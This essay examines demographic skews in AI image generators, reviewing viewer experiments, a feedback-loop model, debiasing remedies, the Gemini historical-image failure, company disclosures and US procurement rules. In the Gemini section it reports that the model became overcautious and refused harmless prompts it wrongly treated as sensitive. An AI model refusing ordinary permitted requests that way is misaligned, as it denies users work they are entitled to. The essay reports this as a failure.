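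Metaxa and colleagues showed people image search results for a job with different proportions of women and people of colour, then asked about their impressions of the job and whether they would feel they belonged in it. Their answers depended on each of these proportions and on their own race and gender. In Vlasceanu and Amodio's first experiment, by contrast, men and women shifted their guesses about the typical worker by similar amounts. So a set of pictures might change everyone's guess equally while making only some viewers feel out of place, and an average over all viewers would hide that difference.

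### Pictures compared with words

Guilbeault and colleagues tested whether looking for pictures of a job affects people more than reading about it. In March 2022, 423 Americans used Google to find either an image or a news description of 22 occupations, such as astronaut, poet and nurse practitioner. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated how strongly they associated an occupation with men or women.

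People who had searched for images scored 0.06 higher on average than either of the other groups, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest association). Reading the news descriptions made no detectable difference. The effect of searching for images was much larger for some occupations. For "model", the association with women was 0.32 among people who read the descriptions and 0.62 among people who searched for images.

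But a stronger association can be a more accurate one. Women are about 87% of American nurses, which would be 0.75 towards women on this scale, so someone who moved from 0.60 to 0.66 for a nurse would have become more accurate.

The participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how much faster people sort words when "male" shares a key with "science" and "female" with "liberal arts" than when the pairs are swapped. The image group showed a stronger link than the control group, and the difference was still there three days later, the longest follow-up in any of these experiments. The difference between the image and text groups could have been due to chance. Psychologists dispute how reliable these tests are, and the researchers call this part of their results suggestive.

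### Generated faces

For *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) ran a preregistered experiment, publishing their plan beforehand, with pictures from Stable Diffusion's SDXL model. Participants saw six generated pictures and then estimated a percentage. For accountants, tailors and mathematical scientists, the pictures showed either six men or three men and three women, and participants estimated what percentage of such workers in the US are men. For chefs, dietitians and journalists, the pictures showed either six white people or one person from each of six racial groups. In two more tests, participants estimated what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards and what percentage of Middle Eastern women cover their heads.

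For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any pictures. Compared with them, people who saw the more varied pictures gave lower estimates on all four questions, and people who saw the uniform pictures gave higher estimates on three. Seeing pictures of six white chefs, dietitians or journalists had no clear effect on estimates of how many people in that job are white.

The pictures in the gender test were realistic examples of what a user would get. SDXL drew accountants as men 91% of the time and tailors as men more than 99% of the time, so a user who asked for six pictures would see only men about 56% of the time for accountants and 97% for tailors. The race test was less realistic. SDXL drew 61% of its chefs as white, so six white chefs in a row would turn up about one time in twenty. Three of the six chefs in the test were also women, although SDXL drew fewer than one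 in 500 chefs as a woman.

A bigger problem is that participants had to write down the apparent age, gender and race of each person before they gave their estimate. After typing "male" six times, a participant can guess what the next question is about and may answer accordingly. Kay and colleagues avoided this by asking distraction questions. AlDahoul and colleagues also describe lower estimates as less biased, but their baseline is the estimates of people who saw no pictures, who may have been wrong too.

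*Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) gives an idea of how large such effects can be. In its experiment on popular media, people guessed on average that men were 65.9% of employees in American banking. The average guess was 61.1% after people saw inclusive content and 68.8% after they saw non-inclusive content, though the increase of about three points could have been chance.

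In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people Stable Diffusion pictures of financial managers, 85% of which were of white men. Viewers then became more likely to pick a white man when asked which of several people was a financial manager. Like the experiment with the six male accountants, this one tested heavily skewed images, so it doesn't show what effect a milder skew would have.

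### Whether it helps to say that a picture is generated

AlDahoul and colleagues told some participants that an AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had, and found no significant difference between the two groups' answers. Labelling pictures as AI-generated may therefore not lead viewers to disregard them.

The experiment bears on the argument that a generated picture of a lawyer can mislead people only if they take it as evidence about real lawyers. Six pictures of male accountants aren't evidence about accountancy, whether an artist or a program made them, yet both sets seem to have changed people's estimates. The pictures may have just made male accountants easier to think of. No group in the experiment believed it was looking at photographs of real accountants, so the results can't show whether the labels weakened the effect.

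Labelling a source as an AI or a person did matter when it gave answers instead of pictures. Glickman and Sharot had people judge whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, then showed them another opinion. When that opinion disagreed with theirs, people changed their answer 33% of the time if it came from an AI and 11% of the time if it came from a person. When the experimenters told people the AI's opinion came from a person, they changed their answer 17% of the time. The two results don't conflict, because people may trust an AI's judgement about faces without trusting its drawings any more than an artist's.

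### Whether small shifts add up

A shift of a few points would matter more if it lasted and grew. Kay and colleagues appeal to cultivation theory, which comes from television research and holds that years of watching gradually bring people's beliefs about the world closer to what they see on screen. If every set of pictures permanently moved someone 7% of the way towards what it showed, ten sets would move them about halfway. Their experiment does not show that the shifts last.

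Glickman and Sharot found that bias grew with repetition. Their participants estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, and after each estimate saw the answer of a program that overstated the percentage by 25 points. Over 30 rounds, their estimates shifted upward by about 2 points. In a longer version with 50 people, the average shift was 5 points, and it increased over time. Participants made each estimate before seeing the program's answer, so they weren't just copying it.

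Nobody in that experiment could check the real number of dots, though, whereas most adults meet some real nurses and see real lawyers in the news. People's accurate first guesses in Kay and colleagues' study could have come from this everyday experience, or from years of looking at Google's pictures, which at the time were also fairly close to the real proportions. The guesses are therefore only weak evidence that experience outweighs images.

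### When generated pictures become training data

Generated pictures can also influence later models. A user posts a generated picture of a lawyer on a web page, a crawler collects it with its caption, and a developer trains the next model on it. Some developers add generated pictures to their datasets directly. MONET, for example, is about 13% generated pictures.

A simple model shows when this would make a skew worse. Suppose men are h per cent of the lawyers in human-made pictures, a fraction g of the training pictures is generated, and every model draws a percentage points more men than it was trained on. If developers keep training new models on this mixture, men's share of the training pictures settles at

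h + a × g / (1 − g)

With h = 70, a = 10 and MONET's proportion of generated pictures, the share of men in the data settles at 71.6%. If half the pictures are generated, it reaches 80%, and the models draw 90% men. If the models copy their data exactly, a is zero and the skew never grows, however many pictures are generated. Even when the models do add to the skew, the loop stays weak while most pictures come from people.

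Some of that addition may come from users choosing which pictures to publish. In one of Kay and colleagues' experiments, people picked the best of eight photographs to represent a job, and they tended to pick someone of the sex more common in that job. The results imply that for a job that is 90% male, a man's picture had roughly 1.7 times the odds of being picked as a comparable woman's. If users generate four pictures of a lawyer and post the one that looks most like a lawyer to them, the posted pictures will be more skewed than the model's output.

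The loop needn't strengthen every skew. AlDahoul and colleagues compared 10,000 SDXL pictures of "a person" with faces from LAION-5B. Men were 65% of the generated people and half of those in the training sample, but white people were 47% of the generated people and 63% of the sample. Feeding those pictures back would make the data more male and less white. (The sample came from captions containing words such as "woman" and "child", so it doesn't match the prompt very closely.)

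Glickman and Sharot measured a complete feedback loop between people and a program that classified faces but did not generate images. They trained the program on the answers of people who judged slightly more than half of the groups of faces to be sad, and it labelled 65% of the groups sad. New participants judged 50% of the groups sad at first and 61% after several rounds with the program. People who learned from other people's answers showed no such increase. The experiment shows that a program can magnify a small human bias and pass it back to people. To show the same for image models, someone would have to train several in succession, each partly on the previous one's pictures, and count the people they draw.

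### An accurate default against an exaggerated one

The accuracy defence depends on whether pictures that match the real workforce affect viewers differently from pictures that exaggerate its imbalances, and none of these experiments reports that comparison. Vlasceanu and Amodio chose jobs for which people had no idea of the real proportions. AlDahoul and colleagues compared pictures showing only men with pictures showing an even split of men and women, whatever the real share. Guilbeault and colleagues compared images with text.

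Kay and colleagues came closest. Some of their sets of eight pictures matched the real workforce, and others showed only one sex, but they report a single effect for all the sets together. They published their data, so someone could analyze the accurate sets separately. In the meantime, the table uses their rule to predict roughly how far apart two viewers with the same starting view would end up if one saw accurate pictures and the other saw only the more common sex.

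| Job | Women in the real job | Predicted difference in their guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot | 5.8% | 0.4 points |
| Registered nurse | 87.3% | 0.9 points |
| Chief executive | 31% | 2.2 points |
| Lawyer | 46% | 3.2 points |

On these figures, exaggeration would matter most in jobs with a fairly even mix of men and women, where image models also tend to add the most men. But the differences are so small that an ordinary experiment could miss them. If people's guesses about lawyers typically vary by 15 points, a test would need about 350 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 3.2-point difference. AlDahoul and colleagues planned for 135 participants, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not one this small. A null result from a study of that size would be weak evidence that exaggeration is harmless.

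Glickman and Sharot did compare an accurate program with a biased one in their experiment with the dots. The program that overstated the number made people's estimates more biased, while the one that always gave the right answer reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. If pictures work the same way, an accurate default would improve people's knowledge of who does a job. That would support the accuracy defence against the complaint that defaults mislead, but the pictures could still put off a woman who knows exactly how many lawyers are women.

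An experiment on that complaint would have to measure interest in the job as well as guesses about it, preferably among teenagers and over months. It could compare an accurate set of pictures of lawyers with an all-male set. For pilots, those two sets would look almost identical, so it would be more useful to compare accurate pictures with no pictures, or with a set showing many more women than airlines employ.

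## Choosing a remedy and deciding who is responsible

A developer can't wait for better experiments on viewers before choosing a default, because any product that draws people already has one. If a company learns that 95 of every 100 lawyers its model draws are men and wants to address this, the right remedy depends on where the skew comes from and what its users need.

| Remedy | When it makes sense | How failure shows |
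|---|---|---|
| Leave the default alone | The proportions already suit the use | Tests find a large gap from the stated reference |
| Rebalance the training data | The pictures or captions are skewed | The retrained model is still skewed |
| Change how the model generates | Its settings add to the skew, or retraining costs too much | Faces and poses become alike, or pictures match the prompt less well |
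| Rewrite the prompt | The prompt leaves the person open | Historical scenes contain the wrong people, or everyone changes in the same way |
| Ask the user | Only the user knows the purpose | Users skip the question |
| Let the user set the proportions | Different users need different mixes | Hardly anyone changes the setting |

Leaving the default alone is reasonable when it already fits. If a service for American newspapers draws 46% of its lawyers as women, changing that would probably make it worse. Doing nothing also takes no work, and a user who wants somebody else can add a word to the prompt. But these are weak reasons to keep a default that draws 95 of 100 lawyers as men, because that doesn't match the American profession.

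### Rebalancing the data

Someone who thinks the fault is in the data will want to fix it there. A developer can collect more pictures of female lawyers or give the existing ones more weight in training. Unlike a change to a product, this fix also reaches people who download the model and run it themselves.

OpenAI has tried modest changes to its training data. When its filters for DALL-E 2 made the model show men more often, it reweighted the remaining pictures, but only to undo the filters' effect. It called fixing the bias that existed before filtering "a difficult sociotechnical task". For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and relied more on narrow ones, which kept more pictures of women in the data. It reports that this reduced the model's bias against drawing women, but gives no figure for the effect.

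To balance the training data, a developer has to consider captions as well as the numbers of men and women pictured. By Seshadri and colleagues' figures for mechanics, a developer with equal numbers of men and women would still have to count each woman whose caption doesn't mention her sex about 2.2 times to balance the men with captions of that kind. The model would then train on the same women more often, which could make its female mechanics look alike. Balancing race and age as well would divide the pictures into many small groups, some of them nearly empty. The developer would have to train the model, generate pictures and count again to know whether the balancing worked.

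### Rewriting the prompt

Prompt rewriting changes the text a model receives without changing the model. If a user types "a firefighter", the product can add "a woman" or "a South Asian man" before the model runs. The developer can do this at little expense and reverse it in an afternoon.

OpenAI began intervening between the user and the model in July 2022. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique that took effect when a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, but didn't explain how it worked. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The company gave no starting figure, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. Its stated aim was to reflect the diversity of the world's population, which is a different target from reflecting the world's firefighters,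 most of whom are men.

By October 2023, OpenAI was openly documenting how it rewrote prompts. Early testers of DALL-E 3 had mostly got images of people who looked white, young and female, so the company tuned ChatGPT, which wrote the final prompts, to describe more varied people. It also reported that early rewrites sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. Words about one person could also change how another looked. When a prompt put a female violinist beside an "Asian" guitarist, she tended to look Asian as well, though calling the guitarist "African" had no such effect.

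Asking a model for diversity can also replace one uniform default with another. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, the September 2025 comparison of five models, tested each occupation with a neutral prompt and with one that explicitly asked for diversity. Some results swung to the opposite extreme under the second prompt.

| Model and job | Neutral prompt | Diversity prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2, CEO | 0% women | 100% women |
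| Grok-2, software engineer | 0% women | 100% women |
| Imagen 4, nurse | 100% women | 40% women |
| Imagen 4, CEO | 100% white | 0% white |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, nurse | 100% white | 100% black |
| FLUX.1-dev, CEO | 56% women | 33% women |

The study made only 10 pictures for each combination of model, job and prompt. That is too few to measure a share well, but enough to detect a complete reversal. No women in ten pictures is consistent with a true share of up to about 31%, and ten women in ten with a share of 69% or more, so Grok-2's CEOs really did change. FLUX.1-dev's drop from 56% to 33% could easily be chance. (The racial percentages leave out anyone the annotators didn't label as Asian, black or white.)

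A likely reason for the reversals is that the model receives the instruction separately for each picture. A single picture of one CEO can't be diverse. If the model responds by drawing someone unlike its usual CEO, it will do so every time, and a hundred pictures will be as uniform as before. A product can avoid this by choosing the added word at random. To match the share of women among employed American lawyers, it would add "woman" to 46% of requests for a lawyer and "man" to the rest.

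### How Gemini came to draw black Nazi soldiers

A product that added random words to every prompt would still get some pictures wrong. Google's Gemini app had this kind of failure in February 2024, three weeks after it began letting users generate pictures of people.

Users found that Gemini changed the race of people in historical scenes. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes outrage over images of black Nazi soldiers and black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, the pictures went viral, and Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February.

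Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained what had happened the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that the feature used a model called Imagen 2, and that Google had tuned it to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. Raghavan said that Google hadn't wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group or to produce inaccurate history.

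He didn't specify whether the tuning changed the model, the prompts or both. Either way, the training data can hardly have contained many photographs of black Nazi soldiers, so Gemini clearly shows that faults in the output don't come only from the data. This doesn't mean that Google also caused any skew Imagen 2 had before the tuning.

The pictures were historically false, and they showed members of a group the Nazis persecuted as the persecutors. Critics of diversity measures took the episode as proof that companies were putting ideology before accuracy. Raghavan's account supports a narrower criticism, that Google applied a rule that was sensible for prompts about dog walkers to prompts where it made no sense. Still, the critics would have had a point even if the pictures had been accurate, because Google had decided whom its users should see and the app's users had no obvious way to know.

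The problem also affected OpenAI's DALL-E 3. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a set of 756 fact-checked test cases about historical groups and instructed DALL-E 3 to make its pictures diverse. The instructions increased the number of genders and races in the pictures but made the make-up of the groups less accurate. The researchers reduced the errors by having a language model recall or look up who had taken part and adding those facts to the prompt.

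OpenAI now tests for the same mistake, using prompts such as "the founding fathers" for which it expects no variation (*Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, 2025). DALL-E 3's pictures matched the expected people 92% of the time, and pictures from its successor, 4o image generation, matched 97% of the time. The test covers only what a model does by default. If a user explicitly asks for a historically inaccurate cast, OpenAI expects the model to draw it, which seems right, since a theatre company might want that.

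### Steering generation without retraining

StayFair reduced skews by changing the guidance rule, and FairPro did so by changing the hidden instruction. Other methods published in 2026 push the pictures towards a chosen proportion as the model generates them.

*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) describes a method that adjusts the numbers representing the prompt. The program first assigns each picture a sex so that the whole set meets the target. Partway through removing the noise, it estimates what the finished picture will look like. CLIP scores whether that estimate looks more like "a male person" or "a female person", and the program shifts the prompt's numbers towards the assigned sex. Other terms in the calculation keep the person recognisable as, say, a CEO. The program has to act early because later changes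 mainly affect details.

The method cut a gender imbalance score from 0.85 to 0.26 on Stable Diffusion 2.1, in a test with 100 pictures of each of six jobs and five repeats. FairFace, not CLIP, labelled the results, so the improvement probably doesn't come just from pictures that fool CLIP. But Stable Diffusion 2.1 is an old model, and the researchers mainly aimed for equal shares, though the method accepts other targets.

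d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, let the operator describe the groups in ordinary sentences and choose any proportion. The program works on a batch of pictures at once. If the target is 40% women and the batch contains ten lawyers, it reserves four places for women and gives them to the four pictures that already look most like women. It then pushes each picture towards its assigned group, and reconsiders the assignments at every step. This disturbs the pictures less than choosing four at random would.

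Pushing hard makes the pictures cluster around a few typical examples. In one illustration, the method turned three of six women into men, but every face ended up centred and looking straight at the camera, which a tester who only counted men and women would have missed. Adding a second push towards rarer kinds of picture brought back some variety in age and pose.

Quotas also don't suit somebody who asks for one picture. If the target is 46% women and the program rounds to whole people, a single picture will always show a man. A product would need to randomise the quota or keep count across users, and each user would still see only one person.

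### Asking the user

A product could ask "Who should the lawyer be?" and offer a few choices, including "surprise me". Asking fits the diagnosis that the prompt is simply incomplete. The user knows whether she is illustrating a news story or a recruitment poster, so she can choose without the developer having to guess.

A picture leaves many details open, and users who have to answer questions about sex, age and race before seeing anything will soon click past the questions, so the product still needs a default. Questions also don't work for a program that orders 5,000 illustrations overnight. Asking makes most sense when the request refers to a real person, as in "my lawyer and me", because a wrong guess misrepresents somebody.

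A standing setting lets users choose proportions once instead of being asked repeatedly. A school could choose an even split, and a newspaper could match the national workforce. But the developer remains responsible for what people get if they never change the setting. Some users will also choose proportions that others find offensive, such as no black lawyers. A developer could reasonably allow that for a film set in 1890s Mississippi and still refuse to make it the default.

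OpenAI already tells users that they can change the people 4o draws through personalisation settings or the prompt itself. It has also said it eventually wants vague prompts to produce people suited to the user's location. That would help the user in Nairobi who has to type "Kenyan", but not a Kenyan in London who wants pictures of home.

### What companies disclose about their defaults

The March 2025 addendum contains some of the most detailed figures a company has published about its own model's default outputs. The figures compare 4o with DALL-E 3 on vague prompts for one person, such as "a doctor".

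| Measure, for prompts about one person | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that produced both sexes in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |

OpenAI acknowledged that the results still favoured men and said it would work on this. The third row uses a lenient measure. A prompt that produced women only 5% of the time would still have a 64% chance of producing at least one in 20 tries, which would count as varied. Even so, more than half of 4o's prompts produced only one sex. A developer that used this measure as its goal could meet it with a model that draws 95% men.

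OpenAI has published less about its newer models. Neither the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) nor the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September) contains figures on the sex or race of the people the models draw by default. Both report how well OpenAI's safeguards catch pictures that break its rules, and the September card gives separate results for sexual, violent and political pictures. The April card mentions a "thinking mode" that researches and elaborates a basic prompt before drawing it, but doesn't explain how that process decides what a person looks like when the prompt doesn't specify. OpenAI may still test the sex and race of its models' default outputs privately.

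### The American order against "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the AI systems that federal agencies buy. The preamble to *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) objects to "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Two of its three examples involve pictures. In one, a model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. In the other, a model refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. The order attributes the first to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. Google said that, with Gemini, it had overlooked the historical cases.

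The binding part of the order is narrower and applies to large language models, which the order defines as models that generate "natural-language responses". Agencies may buy only those that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires truthful answers to prompts that seek factual information. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the second principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt.

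That definition covers a chatbot that rewrites prompts for an image model, but not an image model on its own. The order could therefore plausibly apply to a hidden instruction to vary people's race, and publishing the instruction might be enough to comply. The order doesn't address a default that is 95% male because of the training data, since nobody encoded that default on purpose.

In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to carry out the order. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and set up a way for staff to report violations. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a model or system card, user guides and a channel for complaints, and an agency may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. For tools that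 generate images, agencies need only draw on this guidance "where practicable". The memo expires after two years unless the budget office renews it.

Departments have since written the principles into their own procedures. The Energy Department did so in May 2026 with *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon followed on 20 October with contract templates that its staff can adapt. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, met more resistance to its own AI clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the "unbiased AI principles" among the parts of a draft that Microsoft, Nvidia and others disliked. The final clause took effect on 19 October, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes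 its main purpose as protecting government data in language models.

Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the budget office's memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. This weakness is especially serious for image defaults, because a document can count as a model card without giving any figures on the kinds of people the model depicts.

Some other standards call for more intervention. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which isn't binding, urges governments to keep gender stereotypes out of AI systems and to correct the ones they find. The European Union's AI Act (2024), which is binding, requires developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to check their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination and to act on what they find. An image generator isn't high-risk just because it draws mostly male lawyers. A company can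 comply with all of these rules if it corrects skews openly and depicts the Founding Fathers accurately. However, the American memo lets agencies ask vendors what they changed to satisfy a foreign government, so they could ask about a correction made for Europe.

### Why any target is a value judgement

The American order presents neutrality as adding no judgement. This works fairly well for "the Founding Fathers", because there is a fact about who they were. But a user who asks for "a lawyer" might want a typical American lawyer, a typical lawyer anywhere, or just somebody in a suit, and no fact about lawyers determines which.

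Even if the developer leaves the model as training made it, the share of women in its outputs depends on the guidance scale the developer picks, so there is no single untouched default. The developer also chose the filters, the captions and the pictures. A developer who doesn't consider the sex ratio still makes these choices, but for other reasons, such as sharper pictures.

If developers match images to the actual workforce, they are judging that pictures should inform people about the present, and they must also decide whose workforce to match. An equal split gives more weight to not making anyone look like an exception. OpenAI writes that its figures don't imply a single "correct" balance, and it acknowledged in its earlier card for DALL-E 3 that the chosen mix might not match any actual culture or region.

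Some targets are still better than others. An all-male default for lawyers misrepresents the profession and leaves women out, so it serves hardly any plausible purpose. Reasonable people can disagree about whether 46% or 50% women is better for a general-purpose product, but those figures are much closer to each other than either is to 5%. A developer who wants to avoid imposing a view can state the target, let users change it and publish the results.

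### Dividing the responsibility

It is sensible to hold people responsible for what they could know and change. By that measure, the developer is usually most responsible. It can generate thousands of pictures to check before release, and it controls the training, the default settings and often the product.

Data suppliers have less control over a model's outputs than its developers do. LAION couldn't choose Stable Diffusion's guidance scale, but it could describe who appeared in its dataset and warn people about the pornography in it. A supplier that sells a dataset as ready for training has more responsibility to its customers than a research group that offers one for study has to its users.

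Deployers, the companies that build a product on someone else's model, often can't retrain it. Vought recognises that a reseller may also know little about how the developer built the model, so his memo lets agencies ask such vendors about their own filters and system prompts. But a deployer does know its audience, so a company that sells a tool for making law-firm recruitment posters should test what the tool produces for the prompt "a lawyer", even if the developer has published reassuring figures for the whole model.

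Users are unlikely to detect a skew from four pictures, so it would be unfair to blame them for the model's default. But they choose what to publish, and a recruiter who puts four generated pictures on a careers page could have noticed that they all showed men.

Holding one party responsible doesn't reduce the responsibility of the others. If a web archive supplied skewed pictures, the developer released the model without testing it, and the recruiter published the resulting poster without checking it, then each of them could have prevented it.

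### Whether "nobody intended it" is still an excuse

When a tenant first falls on a broken stair, the landlord can truthfully say that he didn't break it and didn't know about it. Once he has had three letters about it, he can still truthfully say he didn't break it, but that no longer helps him much, because people want to know why he hasn't repaired it.

A developer is in a similar position once audits have made a skew known. It can still fairly say that nobody intended the skew if it is accused of programming the model to prefer white men, but that doesn't answer the charge that it knows about the skew and keeps it. New developers can't easily plead ignorance either, since published audits go back to at least 2023 and Gupta and Brown made 8,000 test pictures on their own computer.

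A developer that knows about a skew doesn't have to accept the first remedy suggested. It may have good reason to doubt an audit, since labelling errors and odd prompts can produce large gaps, but it should then run a better one. It may also have found that the available remedies do more harm than the skew. Google's experience with Gemini makes that a believable reason for caution, but not for doing nothing, because the failure came from applying the correction to the wrong prompts.

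A remedy that slows the product is a harder case. When OpenAI prepared DALL-E 3, it compared several ways of rewriting prompts and scored how closely each followed the company's ideal. Better instructions alone raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second language model to check and rewrite the prompt raised it to 75.3 or 77.1, depending on the setup. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and the user's experience. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another, so we can't tell how much more varied the slower version's pictures would have been. But the company deliberately chose a faster product, and it should defend the remaining skew as a result of that choice.

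Whether such a trade is racist or sexist depends on the reasons behind it. On Garcia's account, the company would have to care less about the skew because of whom it affects. One way to check is to compare how it treats similar faults. Google withdrew pictures of people within days of the complaints about Gemini, while male defaults have lasted for years across the industry. This may not be a double standard, because one screenshot is enough to show that a black Nazi soldier is wrong, while somebody has to count many images to show that too many lawyers are male. A better comparison would be between two patterns that a company had already measured, such as too few women and too few white people, if it fixed only one of them.

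Outsiders can make that comparison only if companies publish their figures. Because OpenAI published figures for 2025, anyone can ask whether the share of men has since fallen from 79%. People have to test the models it released in 2026 themselves, as Entezami and colleagues did for GPT Image 2.
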